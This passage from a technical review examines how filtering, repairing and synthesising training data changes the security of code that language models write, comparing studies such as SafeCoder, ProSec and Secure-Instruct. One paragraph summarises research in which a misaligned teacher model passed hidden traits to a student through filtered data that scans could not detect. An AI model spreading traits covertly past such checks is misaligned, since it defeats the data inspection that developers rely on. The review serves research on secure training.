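Security issues fell by 45%, a large drop but much smaller than the 69% drop in issues overall. Two thirds of the overall reduction came from maintainability issues, most of which were either method names without parentheses, as in `return self.is_ready`, or `if` statements whose branches do the same thing. Some of the missing parentheses may not be faults. In Python, `is_ready` could be a property, which needs no parentheses, but the dataset separates functions from their classes, so nobody can tell whether it is one.

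The security figures fit the idea that a model matches the frequencies in its training data. About 1% of the training functions had a flagged security weakness, and the model trained on the full set produced 0.9 security issues per 100 functions. After training on data in which Semgrep found no such weakness, the rate was still 0.5. Much of the remainder probably comes from the 2 trillion tokens used in pretraining, which Improta and colleagues did not clean. The first column supports this explanation, since the model wrote about as many security issues before fine-tuning as it did after fine-tuning on the full set.

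Results for error handling were mixed. Breaches of good practice, which include missing timeouts and unchecked web responses, fell most. Correctness issues fell least, and the model trained on cleaned data still produced slightly more of them than it had before any fine-tuning. These include unchecked calls to other programs, like the failed copy in the earlier backup example. Each category covers several rules, so these figures are only a rough guide to error handling.

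Improta and colleagues removed every syntax error that Semgrep found in the training set, but syntax errors remained about as common in the model's output. They affected 0.84% of the training functions but about 7% of the output, so the model presumably didn't learn most of them from the training data. Removing bad examples can reduce the errors that a model learns from them, but it can't do much about errors with other causes.

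### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus has a million functions, of which 50,000 (5%) are insecure. A filter catches half of the insecure functions and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It removes 25,000 insecure functions and 19,000 sound ones, 44,000 in total. Of the remaining 956,000 functions, 25,000 (2.6%) are insecure.

In general, let *p* be the insecure share, *r* the share of insecure code that the filter catches, and *f* the share of sound code that it wrongly flags. The odds of insecure code after filtering are

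p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/(1 − f).

For the example, this is 1/19 × 0.5/0.98, or about 0.027, which corresponds to 2.6%. The result depends mainly on *r*. False flags make little difference to security as long as they are rare, but they remove sound code from the training data. In this example, 43% of the deleted functions were sound. These losses could be concentrated in a few areas. If the rule for shell commands flags nearly every function that runs one, the model loses nearly all its examples of running them safely.

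The assumption that a filter catches half of the insecure code is realistic, judging by *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026). Reviewers in that study examined 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written for security-related tasks and found the targeted weakness in 39%. Semgrep caught 54% of the vulnerable programs, and 52% of its flags were correct. CodeQL caught 34%, and 67% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that Semgrep wrongly flagged about 32% of the secure programs and CodeQL about 11%.

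*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) reports a worse result from a test on C and C++. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of vulnerable cases and 47.9% of cases in which programmers had already fixed the vulnerability. Applying these rates to the same million functions gives the following results.

| Filter | Insecure code caught | Sound code wrongly flagged | Functions removed | Insecure share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
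| Worked example | 50% | 2% | 44,000 | 2.6% |
| Semgrep, GPT-4o's programs | 54% | 32% | 330,000 | 3.4% |
| CodeQL, GPT-4o's programs | 34% | 11% | 119,000 | 3.7% |
| Semgrep, C and C++ | 46.5% | 47.9% | 478,000 | 5.1% |

The last filter deletes almost half of the corpus and leaves it slightly less secure than before. However, the lower three rows overstate how often sound code would be wrongly flagged in an ordinary corpus. The sound code in those rows comes from security-sensitive tasks or repaired vulnerabilities, and it often contains the same risky-looking calls as the insecure code. Such calls are rarer in an ordinary corpus. Semgrep flagged only 5% of the functions in Improta and colleagues' training set, so it can't have wrongly flagged 32% of the sound ones.

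Missed weaknesses are the more serious problem. Improta and colleagues inspected 400 of Semgrep's findings by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct, but inspecting flagged code can't show what the analyser missed. Even a detector tuned to particular patterns can miss some of them. According to a figure that He and colleagues cite, a detector from the benchmark CyberSecEval found 79% of the insecure patterns its 189 rules were meant to cover.

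These misses also affect how to interpret the 45% reduction, because Semgrep both filtered the training data and checked the model's output. Suppose a model in the worked example exactly reproduced the frequencies in the filtered corpus. The same analyser would find no insecure code in its output, which would look like a 100% reduction, although the true rate would have fallen only from 5% to 2.6%. The weaknesses the analyser misses would rise slightly, from 2.5% to 2.6%, because filtering left them in a smaller corpus.

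Semgrep therefore measured the effect only on the weaknesses that its rules describe. The effect on other weaknesses could be close to zero. It could also be substantial if carelessly written functions tend to have several flaws, since deleting a function for one flaw also removes the rest. Grading the output with a different analyser, or attacking the programs as they run, would help settle this. Comparing two graders' overall rates is not enough. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, Semgrep rated 60% of the programs secure and the human reviewers 61%, yet they agreed on only 65% of individual programs.

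### How far the result generalises

The experiment cleaned only the fine-tuning data, which makes it realistic for a company that adapts an existing model and can't change the pretraining corpus. Such a company could still cut detectable security issues by nearly half. The experiment didn't test how much more a clean pretraining corpus would help. It also didn't include reinforcement learning, which could restore a weakness if the code containing it passes every functional test.

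Improta and colleagues trained one model on each version of the data. Their significance test accounts for variation between the 551,641 prompts but not between training runs. The model trained on the full set produced far more maintainability issues per function than either the training data or the original model, so the high number could partly be an accident of a single run. A third model, trained after deleting 257,000 functions at random, would be a useful control. But losing 6% of the data is unlikely to cut security issues by 45% on its own, so the main conclusion would probably hold.

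The experiment covers one language and one model far weaker than those now in use. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, which may make the model more likely to reproduce patterns from that data. Developers' requests are usually less like docstrings, so the model would draw more on what it learned from other data.

Xia and Alalfi ran a similar, smaller experiment, but it adds very little. They took 113,811 functions from CodeSearchNet, made a second version of the dataset without the 6,965 that Bandit flagged, and fine-tuned CodeT5, a small model, on each version. They then gave both models five prompts, three times each, and got the same answer every time. When asked for encryption, both models repeated the same few argument checks more than 40 times and never encrypted anything. Their code for running a shell command and evaluating an expression was also unusable.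 Both models did load data safely from a JSON file.

Only the request to look up a user in an SQL database produced an informative difference between the two models. The model trained on the full set inserted the username directly into the query, while the other used placeholders, which keep an attacker's input separate from the SQL. The safer version still repeated its conditions many times and needed correction before it could run. A single difference between two models could easily be due to chance, and Xia and Alalfi acknowledge that the poor quality of the code limits their conclusions.

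### Rewriting flawed code instead of deleting it

Deleting a bad example doesn't add a better one, so Xue and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to rewrite functions in which SonarQube had found code smells. This removed 91.6% of the smells. They then fine-tuned three models on the original and rewritten versions of CodeSearchNet. The table shows the number of smells in 1,000 generated functions and the share of one-line completions that passed a project's own tests.

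| Model | Smells: no fine-tuning | Smells: original data | Smells: rewritten data | Passed: no fine-tuning | Passed: original data | Passed: rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 137 | 167 | 34 | 73.0% | 66.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 | 81.6% | 78.7% | 88.3% |

Most of these smells were badly formed names, but the others fell by 58% to 80% too. SonarQube selected the code for rewriting and graded the output, so the first half of the table has the same circularity as Improta and colleagues' result. The completion scores avoid this problem because they come from real tests. However, part of the gain in those scores may come from learning to imitate DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rather than from the absence of smells.

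None of the smells was a security weakness, so the study shows only that models pick up style from their data and that a rewritten dataset can change that style. Rewriting code also risks breaking it, which deletion doesn't. When Xue and colleagues ran the tests of 50 projects, 91.3% of the rewrites preserved the code's behaviour. A security repair is often harder than renaming a variable, and a filter that broke one function in eleven would add new defects to the data.

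*On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation* (Kuang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways to improve training data and also finds that new code helps more than deletion. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on three sets of programming problems. For cleaning, they removed any solution that failed tests or had a severe warning from Semgrep. For synthesis, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote new solutions, and the researchers used those that passed the tests. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

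| Training data | APPS | CodeContests | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.8% | 6.4% | 39.0% |
| Cleaned | 9.7% | 7.0% | 41.1% |
| Synthesised | 14.2% | 11.1% | 43.7% |

The gains from cleaning are small. On the 122 test problems in CodeContests, the average gain was less than one problem per model. Cleaning also improved the average Pylint score on all three sets, but Kuang and colleagues did not measure security. Their training problems mostly involve short algorithms, which seldom handle passwords, files or network connections, so a security test might have found little.

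### Filtering during pretraining

Removing bad code before or during pretraining should have a stronger effect, because models learn most of their coding patterns at that stage, but such experiments take a lot of computing power. As a compromise, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B for 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code, and changed only the Python portion between runs. Each run took about 1,580 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips.

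They first removed the 9.7% of files that did not compile under Python 3.10, then the lowest-scoring third of the remaining files, as rated by Pylint. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then rewrote the surviving code, first to improve its style and then to make it efficient and self-contained. The table gives the share of problems solved after training on 50 billion tokens. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with more thorough tests.

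| Python data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Without files that fail to compile | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Also without low Pylint scores | 39.5% | 33.2% |
| Rewritten for style | 48.6% | 41.1% |
| Rewritten again for efficiency and completeness | 54.0% | 48.1% |

Removing the files that failed to compile raised one score by a point and lowered the other slightly. Scores within a single run varied about as much between consecutive checkpoints, so this step had no clear effect at the end of training. He and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such filtering improves correctness, but this step alone doesn't support that claim. Rewriting had a much larger effect, though again the model may have benefited from imitating a stronger one.

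Neither filter would have caught the three defects in the opening examples. Compiling a file checks only its syntax, so a function that imports `urllib2` passes if the rest of the file is valid Python 3. Fujii and colleagues also switched off Pylint's warnings about failed imports, because those depend on what is installed on the machine. Code that uses ECB mode or an unchecked copy is also syntactically valid. A model trained on code that passed strict quality filters can therefore still learn all three defects.

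A side effect of the rewriting is good evidence that habits in pretraining data carry over to the code a model writes. The style guide requires function names in lower case with underscores, and the rewritten data followed it. The resulting model renamed functions in the benchmark MBPP, whose tasks use names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, and its code failed because the tests called the original names. If pretraining data can instil a naming habit strong enough to override an explicit request, it could plausibly instil secure coding habits too, but Fujii and colleagues did not test security.

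Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, now sells a service that repairs and filters training data for code models. In *Announcing SonarSweep*, its chief executive, Shaukat, reports that fine-tuning on the processed data produced up to 67% fewer vulnerabilities and up to 42% fewer bugs, with no loss of functional correctness. The tests used 4,442 Java assignments and models ranging from 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The percentages are best results, not averages. They add little independent support because they are Sonar's own figures and the company assessed the code with its own analysis, but they suggest that the method isn't limited to small models.

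### Do models need insecure code to recognise it?

Developers also use models to review code, and a model trained without any SQL queries built by joining strings might not recognize them as dangerous. None of these retraining experiments tested whether the models could find vulnerabilities, so a decline in that ability could have gone unnoticed.

The closest evidence comes from research on toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares models pretrained after different amounts of toxic text had been removed from their data. The models with the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) finds that adding toxic text to the pretraining corpus made the original model more toxic, but once the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those pretrained on more toxic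 text produced less of it. If the same is true of insecure code, it might be better to keep it in pretraining and correct the model afterwards. Improta and colleagues trained their second model in roughly that order.

Code may differ from toxic language, however, because insults usually appear among angry replies and other signs that they are insults, while nothing in a file identifies an insecure function as unsafe. A model trained on thousands of such functions could learn to write them without learning that they are dangerous.

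*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) supports this view. In a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and secure programs, none of the models, which included the open code models Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama and a Claude model, could reliably tell the two apart when asked. Larger models did only slightly better, and several models tended to call everything secure. The models' training data almost certainly included a lot of insecure code.

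Other tests gave more encouraging results but are less informative. Blain and Noiseux had models review their own code, and every program was vulnerable, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. Mistral Large found the flaw in all 17 of its programs, but a model of the same name did no better than chance when Damie and colleagues had models choose between flawed and repaired functions.

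Models may learn to recognise vulnerabilities mainly from explanations, such as security advisories, code reviews and the messages that accompany fixes. A filter that deletes only insecure functions would leave most of this text in place. But the explanations models have learned so far seem incomplete. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, finds that models can often identify a security rule but are less reliable at explaining why breaking it creates a vulnerability. It recommends training examples that follow an attacker's input to the dangerous operation and then show the smallest change that blocks the attack. These examples need the insecure code, so a developer would have to keep it and pair it with its repair.

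A model would still learn something about insecure code from the examples an imperfect filter misses, which number 25,000 functions in the worked example. But an analyser applies the same rules everywhere, so it removes nearly every instance of some insecure patterns and leaves others untouched. Any loss in the model's ability to recognise weaknesses would therefore be greatest for those that analysers already detect well, and a developer could compensate by running the analyser on the model's output.

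## Faulty pairs and curated instruction data

Training on insecure code and its repair works only if the repair is the only difference between the two versions. The halves of any other parallel pair must also match, because a mismatch can mislead the model even if each half is sound. A static analyser rarely detects a mismatch because it checks only the code.

### How two sound halves can mislead

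A docstring can go out of date while the code remains correct.

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    """Return the invoice if this user may see it."""
    return db.get(Invoice, invoice_id)
```

Suppose this function once checked the user's permission. The team then moved the check into code that runs before every request, and nobody changed the docstring. The project is still secure, but a model trained on this function without the rest of the project learns that code without a permission check satisfies a request for one.

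A description can also omit the condition that makes the code safe. A function in a build script might pass its input to the system shell and be described as "run a command and return its output". This is safe as long as only the developers choose the command. Because the description omits that condition, a model may write the same code for a website where visitors supply part of the command. When the code is secure, however, leaving security out of the description can help. If descriptions of secure code always mention security, the model may add safeguards only when a request asks for them, whereas pairing secure code with a plain description makes safeguards the default.

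Pairs taken from commits have a different problem, because programmers often change several things at once. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, inspected three collections of security fixes by hand. One collection classified a commit as a path traversal fix because its message contained words such as "path" and "fix", but the commit only changed a directory name. Another commit repaired a flaw in the malware scanner YARA but also tidied up a function. A third repaired the network tool tcpdump with a check that exists only in that project, so a model could not use it anywhere else.

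Translation between programming languages can turn a safe call into an unsafe one. This Java code creates a six-digit code for resetting a password:

```java
SecureRandom random = new SecureRandom();
int code = random.nextInt(1_000_000);
```

Here are two possible Python versions:

```python
code = random.randrange(1_000_000)    # predictable
code = secrets.randbelow(1_000_000)   # hard to predict
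```

Both return a whole number from 0 to 999,999, so a functional test passes either way. Python's `random` module is meant for things like simulations and games, and someone who sees enough of its output can calculate what comes next. An attacker could request several codes for their own account and then predict the code for another account.

The first Python line would be the right choice in a dice game. Bandit warns about `random`, but a filter that deleted every such line would also remove legitimate uses like this one. Comparing the two halves of the pair is more precise, because the secure generator in the Java code shows that the program needs one. A model could also write the first line without having trained on a faulty pair. If its training data has few examples of how `SecureRandom` translates, it may use the most common Python code for getting a random number, which would be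 a biased mapping.

### Security defects in translated code

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Code Crosses Borders*, measured how often models lose safeguards when translating code. They collected 720 files containing either a known vulnerability or its fix, 85% of them from real projects, and asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 to translate them. Two security researchers independently reviewed each of the 6,000 translations, and a third settled disagreements.

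| Translation | Worked correctly | Repaired code that became vulnerable | Vulnerable code that stayed vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 63.1% | 42.6% | 69.3% |
| Java to Go | 60.1% | 38.5% | 65.7% |
| PHP to Python | 62.9% | 41.5% | 75.7% |
| PHP to Go | 62.0% | 37.6% | 72.7% |
| C or C++ to Rust | 70.5% | 18.2% | 54.5% |

Rust had the best results, probably because its compiler rejects many memory errors. Qwen2.5-Max made 28.6% of the repaired files vulnerable again, and GPT-4o mini 45%.

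Chang and colleagues then sorted the 1,549 translations that had introduced a weakness. In 16.7% of them, the model had left out a secure function without replacing it, and in another 7.1% it had chosen the wrong equivalent, as in the `SecureRandom` example. Leaving out a secure function was much more common for SQL injection, where it made up 43.7% of the errors. Missing input checks were the most frequent problem overall.

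In the first four rows of the table, the share of translations that did not work is close to the share that lost a safeguard. Many of the same translations may therefore have failed in both ways, and the risk from a translation that passes its tests could be well below 40%.

These results do not show where the mistakes came from, because the researchers examined only the models' output. Well-known collections of matched programs, such as CodeNet and AVATAR, consist mostly of algorithm problems, which rarely involve passwords or databases. Training on them would give a model few examples of how security functions correspond between languages. This points more to missing pairs than to faulty ones, but checking would require an audit of the translation data. As recently as December 2025, *SoK* described the security effect of translation as not systematically measured. In tests by Chang and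 colleagues, adding security knowledge from earlier failures to the prompt reduced the new vulnerabilities by 32.8%, so the models could use some of the right functions when reminded.

### Does a better match produce a better model?

In *DataRecipe*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of improving pairs of descriptions and Python code. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 7 billion parameters on small sets of these pairs, then changed the data and repeated the training.

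| Change to the data | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reformat the code with six automatic tools | Mixed | 0.986 |
| Have GPT-3.5 correct mismatches between description and code | Mixed | 0.129 |
| Have GPT-4 rewrite every example as a complete, annotated function | Better for every model on every test | 0.00006 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no real effect. The effect of correcting mismatches varied widely between models, from a 51% fall in score to a 46% rise.

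The correction raised the average match score of the pairs only from 83.9 to 86.2 out of 100, so the models had little improvement to learn from, and the result does not show that mismatches hardly matter. The model that assigned the scores had learned to recognise mismatches from descriptions paired with random code, so it may well overlook a docstring that is wrong about one permission check.

The third change's success also has more than one possible explanation. Two of the main tests, HumanEval and MBPP, ask for complete functions, so the rewritten data looked more like the tests. GPT-4 may also have improved the code while changing its form. Form clearly matters, though. CoNaLa, a set of one-line answers from Stack Overflow, had the best match score (91.7), yet training on it reduced DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's score on HumanEval from 33.5% to 18.3%. Kim and colleagues did not measure security.

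### 803 checked fixes against 15,207 unchecked ones

He and Vechev kept only pairs in which the change was a genuine security fix that could apply to other projects. This left 803 pairs in Python, C and C++, covering nine types of weakness. They used the pairs to train a prefix, a small set of extra numbers that steers a model while its own weights stay the same. With the prefix, the share of secure programs from CodeGen 2.7B, a 2022 model, rose from 59.1% to 92.3%, while the model's HumanEval score fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

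They then trained another prefix on all 15,207 pairs from the original collections. This set was about 19 times as large and included the 803 checked pairs, but the resulting model wrote less secure code and solved fewer programming problems.

The training method probably made the unchecked data more harmful. It applies the security part of the training only to the code that a commit changed, assuming that the change determines whether the program is secure. In a clean pair the change is the repair, but when a commit renames a directory, the method trains the model on the new name as if the name affected security.

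The experiment doesn't fully separate quality from quantity, since using the larger set also meant about 19 times as much training, with settings chosen for the smaller one. Training on 803 random pairs from the unchecked collections would have been a useful control. The comparison also covers only one model. Still, more than 14,000 extra pairs brought no benefit, which is hard to explain if most of them were good examples.

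The checked pairs also taught the model some error handling. Null pointer errors were one of the nine weaknesses, and the original model often made them by using the result of `malloc` without checking it. With the prefix, the model was much more likely to check the result, and in one example it also checked whether reading the input had failed, which the researchers had not asked for.

### SafeCoder and its two loss terms

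Checking commits by hand is slow, so He, Vero and colleagues (2024) automated most of the work for SafeCoder, the method they present in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Public GitHub commits | Over 145 million |
| Message contains security keywords, and the change is small (at most 40 lines and two files) | 150,000 |
| CodeQL can analyse the project | 25,000 |
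| CodeQL finds a weakness before the commit and none of that type after it | 1,211 |
| Balanced between weaknesses and cleaned | 465 |

These figures make security fixes look rarer than they are. Five in six of the commits that passed the keyword search were dropped because CodeQL could not analyse the project, usually for lack of libraries. If the dropped commits had contained fixes at the same rate as the others, the search would have found about 7,000. The CodeQL check also lets through commits that merely rewrite the flaw in a form it doesn't recognise. When Chang and colleagues tested CodeQL on 60 translated Python files, it found only 29% of the vulnerable ones.

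For each pair, GPT-4 wrote an instruction that described what both versions do but did not mention security. One instruction is to write a Python function that generates an RSA key. The secure answer creates a 2,048-bit key, the vulnerable one creates a 1,024-bit key, and the rest of the code is identical.

SafeCoder trains on the two answers with different loss terms. Let *i* be the instruction, *s* the secure program and *v* the vulnerable one. The mask *m* is 1 for each token of *s* that differs from *v* and 0 for the others, and *n* is the corresponding mask for *v*. The terms are

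L_sec = −Σₜ mₜ · ln P(sₜ | i, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

L_vul = −Σₜ nₜ · ln(1 − P(vₜ | i, v₁ … vₜ₋₁)).

The first term falls as the changed tokens in the secure version become more likely, and the second falls as the changed tokens in the vulnerable version become less likely. The masks exclude the code that both versions share.

The RSA pair can be simplified by treating the key size as a single token with only two possible values, 2,048 bits with probability *q* and 1,024 bits with probability 1 − *q*. Ordinary training on both answers would give a loss of −ln *q* − ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.5, so the model would learn to write each version half the time. SafeCoder's loss is −ln *q* − ln(1 − (1 − *q*)) = −2 ln *q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1. Because this training objective includes security, the model no longer has to match the frequencies in its data.

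The second term, L_vul, would not be enough alone. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a 2,048-bit key and 0.6 to a 1,024-bit key, and the entire 0.6 then shifts to a 512-bit key. L_vul falls from 0.92 to zero even though the 512-bit key is weaker. L_sec stays at 0.92 because it falls only when the secure 2,048-bit key becomes more likely.

He, Vero and colleagues added the 803 pairs from He and Vechev and mixed the resulting 1,268 examples with ordinary instruction data. They trained six open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. With SafeCoder, 89% to 93% of the models' programs were secure, compared with 59% to 70% after ordinary instruction tuning. Every model lost between 0.9 and 2.7 percentage points on HumanEval.

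The researchers also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed.

| Version | StarCoder 1B: secure programs | Phi-2: secure programs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Without the penalty on vulnerable code | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Without the masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Without the 465 new pairs | 74.1% | 69.2% |

The new pairs made the largest difference, mainly because they covered more types of weakness. On weaknesses missing from the training data, only one of four models clearly improved, and StarCoder 1B became slightly worse.

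Later tests were less favourable. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) tested two SafeCoder models on CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program to check that it both works and is secure. CodeLlama 7B passed 7.1% of tasks with SafeCoder and 8.9% in its original form. Mistral 7B passed 11.5% with SafeCoder and 12.5% in its original form. The 90% figures therefore apply to weaknesses covered in training, as judged by CodeQL, and are not a good guide to how secure the models are in general.

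### Pairs written by language models

If GitHub yields only a few hundred usable pairs, a language model can write more. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to combine ordinary programming tasks with CWE descriptions, producing tasks where a programmer could easily make a particular mistake. For example, a request to find the first non-repeating character in a text became a request for a web page that does the same and displays the text. If the page doesn't neutralise the text before displaying it, an attacker can insert a script.

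The model that they wanted to improve then attempted each task. When a static analyser found a weakness, the same model received the finding and repaired its own code. The vulnerable and repaired versions formed a pair for preference training, in which a model learns to make one answer more likely than another. For each pair, ProSec minimises

−ln σ(β(a_w − a_l) − γ),

where a_w is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer and a_l that of the other. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win.

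A model trained only on these pairs might neutralise text everywhere, even in a program that just prints it to the screen. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs for the original, harmless task, with the ordinary program preferred over the "repaired" one. They tested two models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Training | Vulnerable programs | HumanEval in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None added | 50.6% | 32.4% |
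| | Preference training on SafeCoder's pairs | 44.7% | 28.9% |
| | ProSec | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B | None added | 52.0% | 24.9% |
| | Preference training on SafeCoder's pairs | 40.3% | 27.8% |
| | ProSec | 26.0% | 29.0% |

ProSec's dataset was seven times as large as SafeCoder's, but size does not explain all of its advantage. In a smaller test, 33.1% of programs were vulnerable after training on SafeCoder's data, 28.9% after training on a ProSec sample of the same size, and 25.0% after training on the full ProSec data.

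The harmless pairs were essential for preserving the model's ability to write working code. With only a tenth of them, the vulnerable share fell to 5.9%, but the model solved just 15.3% of programming problems, down from 42.8% before training. Judged on security alone, this version would have looked best, because a model that rarely writes working code has few chances to write vulnerable code.

Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to write both halves of each pair. They combined 534 descriptions of security issues with 75 Python libraries that are easy to misuse. For each of about 10,000 combinations, GPT-4o wrote a task, an insecure program, a secure program and an explanation of the difference. CodeQL and Bandit checked the secure programs, and GPT-4o revised them once using the findings.

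They first trained four models to write the explanation followed by the secure program. They then applied localised preference optimisation (LPO), which computes the preference loss only on the tokens that differ between the two programs. To keep the rest of the code from getting worse, LPO adds ordinary training on the remaining tokens of the secure program. The table shows the share of programs with at least one weakness on the SecurityEval benchmark and the share of Python problems solved.

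| Model | Insecure: original | Insecure: secure examples only | Insecure: with LPO | Solved: original | Solved: secure examples only | Solved: with LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.7B | 56.0% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 15.6% | 30.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 14.7% | 27.4% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

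For StarCoder2, the same preference training over all tokens left 32.0% of programs insecure, no better than training on the secure examples alone. This supports the earlier findings of SafeCoder and of He and Vechev that focusing training on the changed code improves results. Removing the additional training on the other tokens lowered the insecure share further, to 8.0%, but also reduced the share of problems solved from 38.9% to 27.4%. Some models had learned to write code that didn't parse, and the analysers reported no problems in that code.

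Unlike SafeCoder, LPO also helped with weaknesses that were missing from its training data. When Saqib and colleagues removed from the training data all examples of the weaknesses tested in two of their benchmarks, StarCoder2 wrote insecure code in 16.6% of cases on SecurityEval, still far below the original 56.3%. The remaining data covered hundreds of related weaknesses, so this was an easier test than one with an entirely new kind of flaw.

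Li and colleagues compared two ways of generating data for Secure-Instruct. In one, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote deliberately vulnerable programs and repaired them. CodeQL and SonarQube both had to confirm each vulnerability. They did so for only 475 of 1,560 programs, and the repairs produced 856 pairs. In the other, the models wrote 15,600 secure programs directly, and each had to pass both analysers. Li and colleagues trained on the pairs with SafeCoder's method and on the secure programs with ordinary instruction tuning.

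| Model | Working and secure: original | Working and secure: pairs | Working and secure: secure programs | HumanEval: original | HumanEval: pairs | HumanEval: secure programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 8.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 25.5% | 34.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 17.9% | 18.3% | 23.0% | 31.6% | 25.9% |
| CodeGen2 7B | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.5% | 15.3% | 8.1% | 16.3% |
| StarCoder 1B | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 10.9% |

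The first three columns of results come from CWEval, on which two models improved substantially and two hardly at all. Training on the pairs nearly halved the HumanEval scores of CodeGen2 and StarCoder. All four models looked better on the researchers' own benchmark, where CodeQL rated 57% to 70% of their output secure after training on the secure programs.

These results raise the question of whether the insecure half of a pair is necessary. When Li and colleagues cut the set of secure programs to about the size of the paired set, the two sets gave nearly the same security. By contrast, He, Vero and colleagues isolated the effect of SafeCoder's penalty on vulnerable code by keeping the secure examples the same, and SafeCoder lost 5 to 12 points without it. The two findings are compatible, because the secure programs in Li and colleagues' smaller set covered 78 combinations of weakness and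 language, twice as many as the pairs, and this wider coverage may have made up for the missing insecure examples. Adding secure examples could be the simpler choice for a developer who can generate data cheaply. The complete Secure-Instruct data cost about $224 to generate.

### What synthetic pairs inherit

Before the revision, CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37.4% of GPT-4o's supposedly secure programs. Saqib and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on several versions of the data, which gives a rare measure of how flaws in the pairs carry over to the trained model.

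| Version of the data | Flawed "secure" programs in the data | Insecure output | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One revision | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One revision, remaining flawed examples removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three revisions | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

In the first two rows, the share of insecure programs is about the same in the output as in the data, which looks like frequency matching. But deleting the remaining flawed examples did not lower the rate further. The last 11% or so must have another source, perhaps patterns learned in pretraining or weaknesses that the training tasks didn't cover. Each row comes from one trained model, so differences of a percentage point or less mean little.

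The extra revisions led GPT-4o to over-engineer its code to satisfy the analysers. The students showed a similar tendency after preference training, with some adding more `try` and `except` blocks and wrapping simple library calls in extra functions. Saqib and colleagues mention that this reduces correctness, but it could also harm error handling, since a handler added to make code look careful may hide a failure.

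A student model can write insecure code less often than its teacher. On SecurityEval, GPT-4o wrote insecure programs 53.2% of the time, even with a prompt about security, compared with 11.4% for the StarCoder2 model trained on data that GPT-4o had revised. The analysers made this possible by flagging what GPT-4o needed to correct. But the same two analysers also scored the output, so any weakness that both fail to detect could have passed from GPT-4o to the student without affecting the score.

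Synthetic data can also reproduce the narrow range of a teacher model's output. Saqib and colleagues found that simple requests for insecure code mostly produced easy examples of common weaknesses, so they supplied the issues and libraries themselves. Xu and colleagues had the same problem with tasks and kept only the 2,000 most varied of every 10,000. Neither measure controls which library or version the teacher uses within a task. If a teacher nearly always writes the same outdated version number, thousands of synthetic pairs will repeat it, and deduplication won't remove them because the rest of each program differs.

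A student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up some of the teacher's traits even when the data shows no visible sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a copy of the original model on them, and this student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. They saw the same effect with code and with written reasoning. In another test, the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and its number sequences passed some of the misalignment on to the student. The effect did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

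This makes it an unlikely problem for LPO and Secure-Instruct, whose teacher and student models come from different companies. In ProSec the model learns from its own code, so it can hardly acquire a trait it doesn't already have. The risk is greater for a developer who uses one version of a model to write training data for another version with the same base. Nobody has shown that a preference for weak cryptography can spread this way, but if it can, scanning the data for weak cryptography would not stop it.

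### Reinforcement learning on a vulnerability reward

Preference training uses pairs prepared in advance. Reinforcement learning could instead scan each program the model writes during training and lower the reward for every weakness found, so training would adapt as the model's mistakes change. Xu and colleagues name this as a next step for ProSec.

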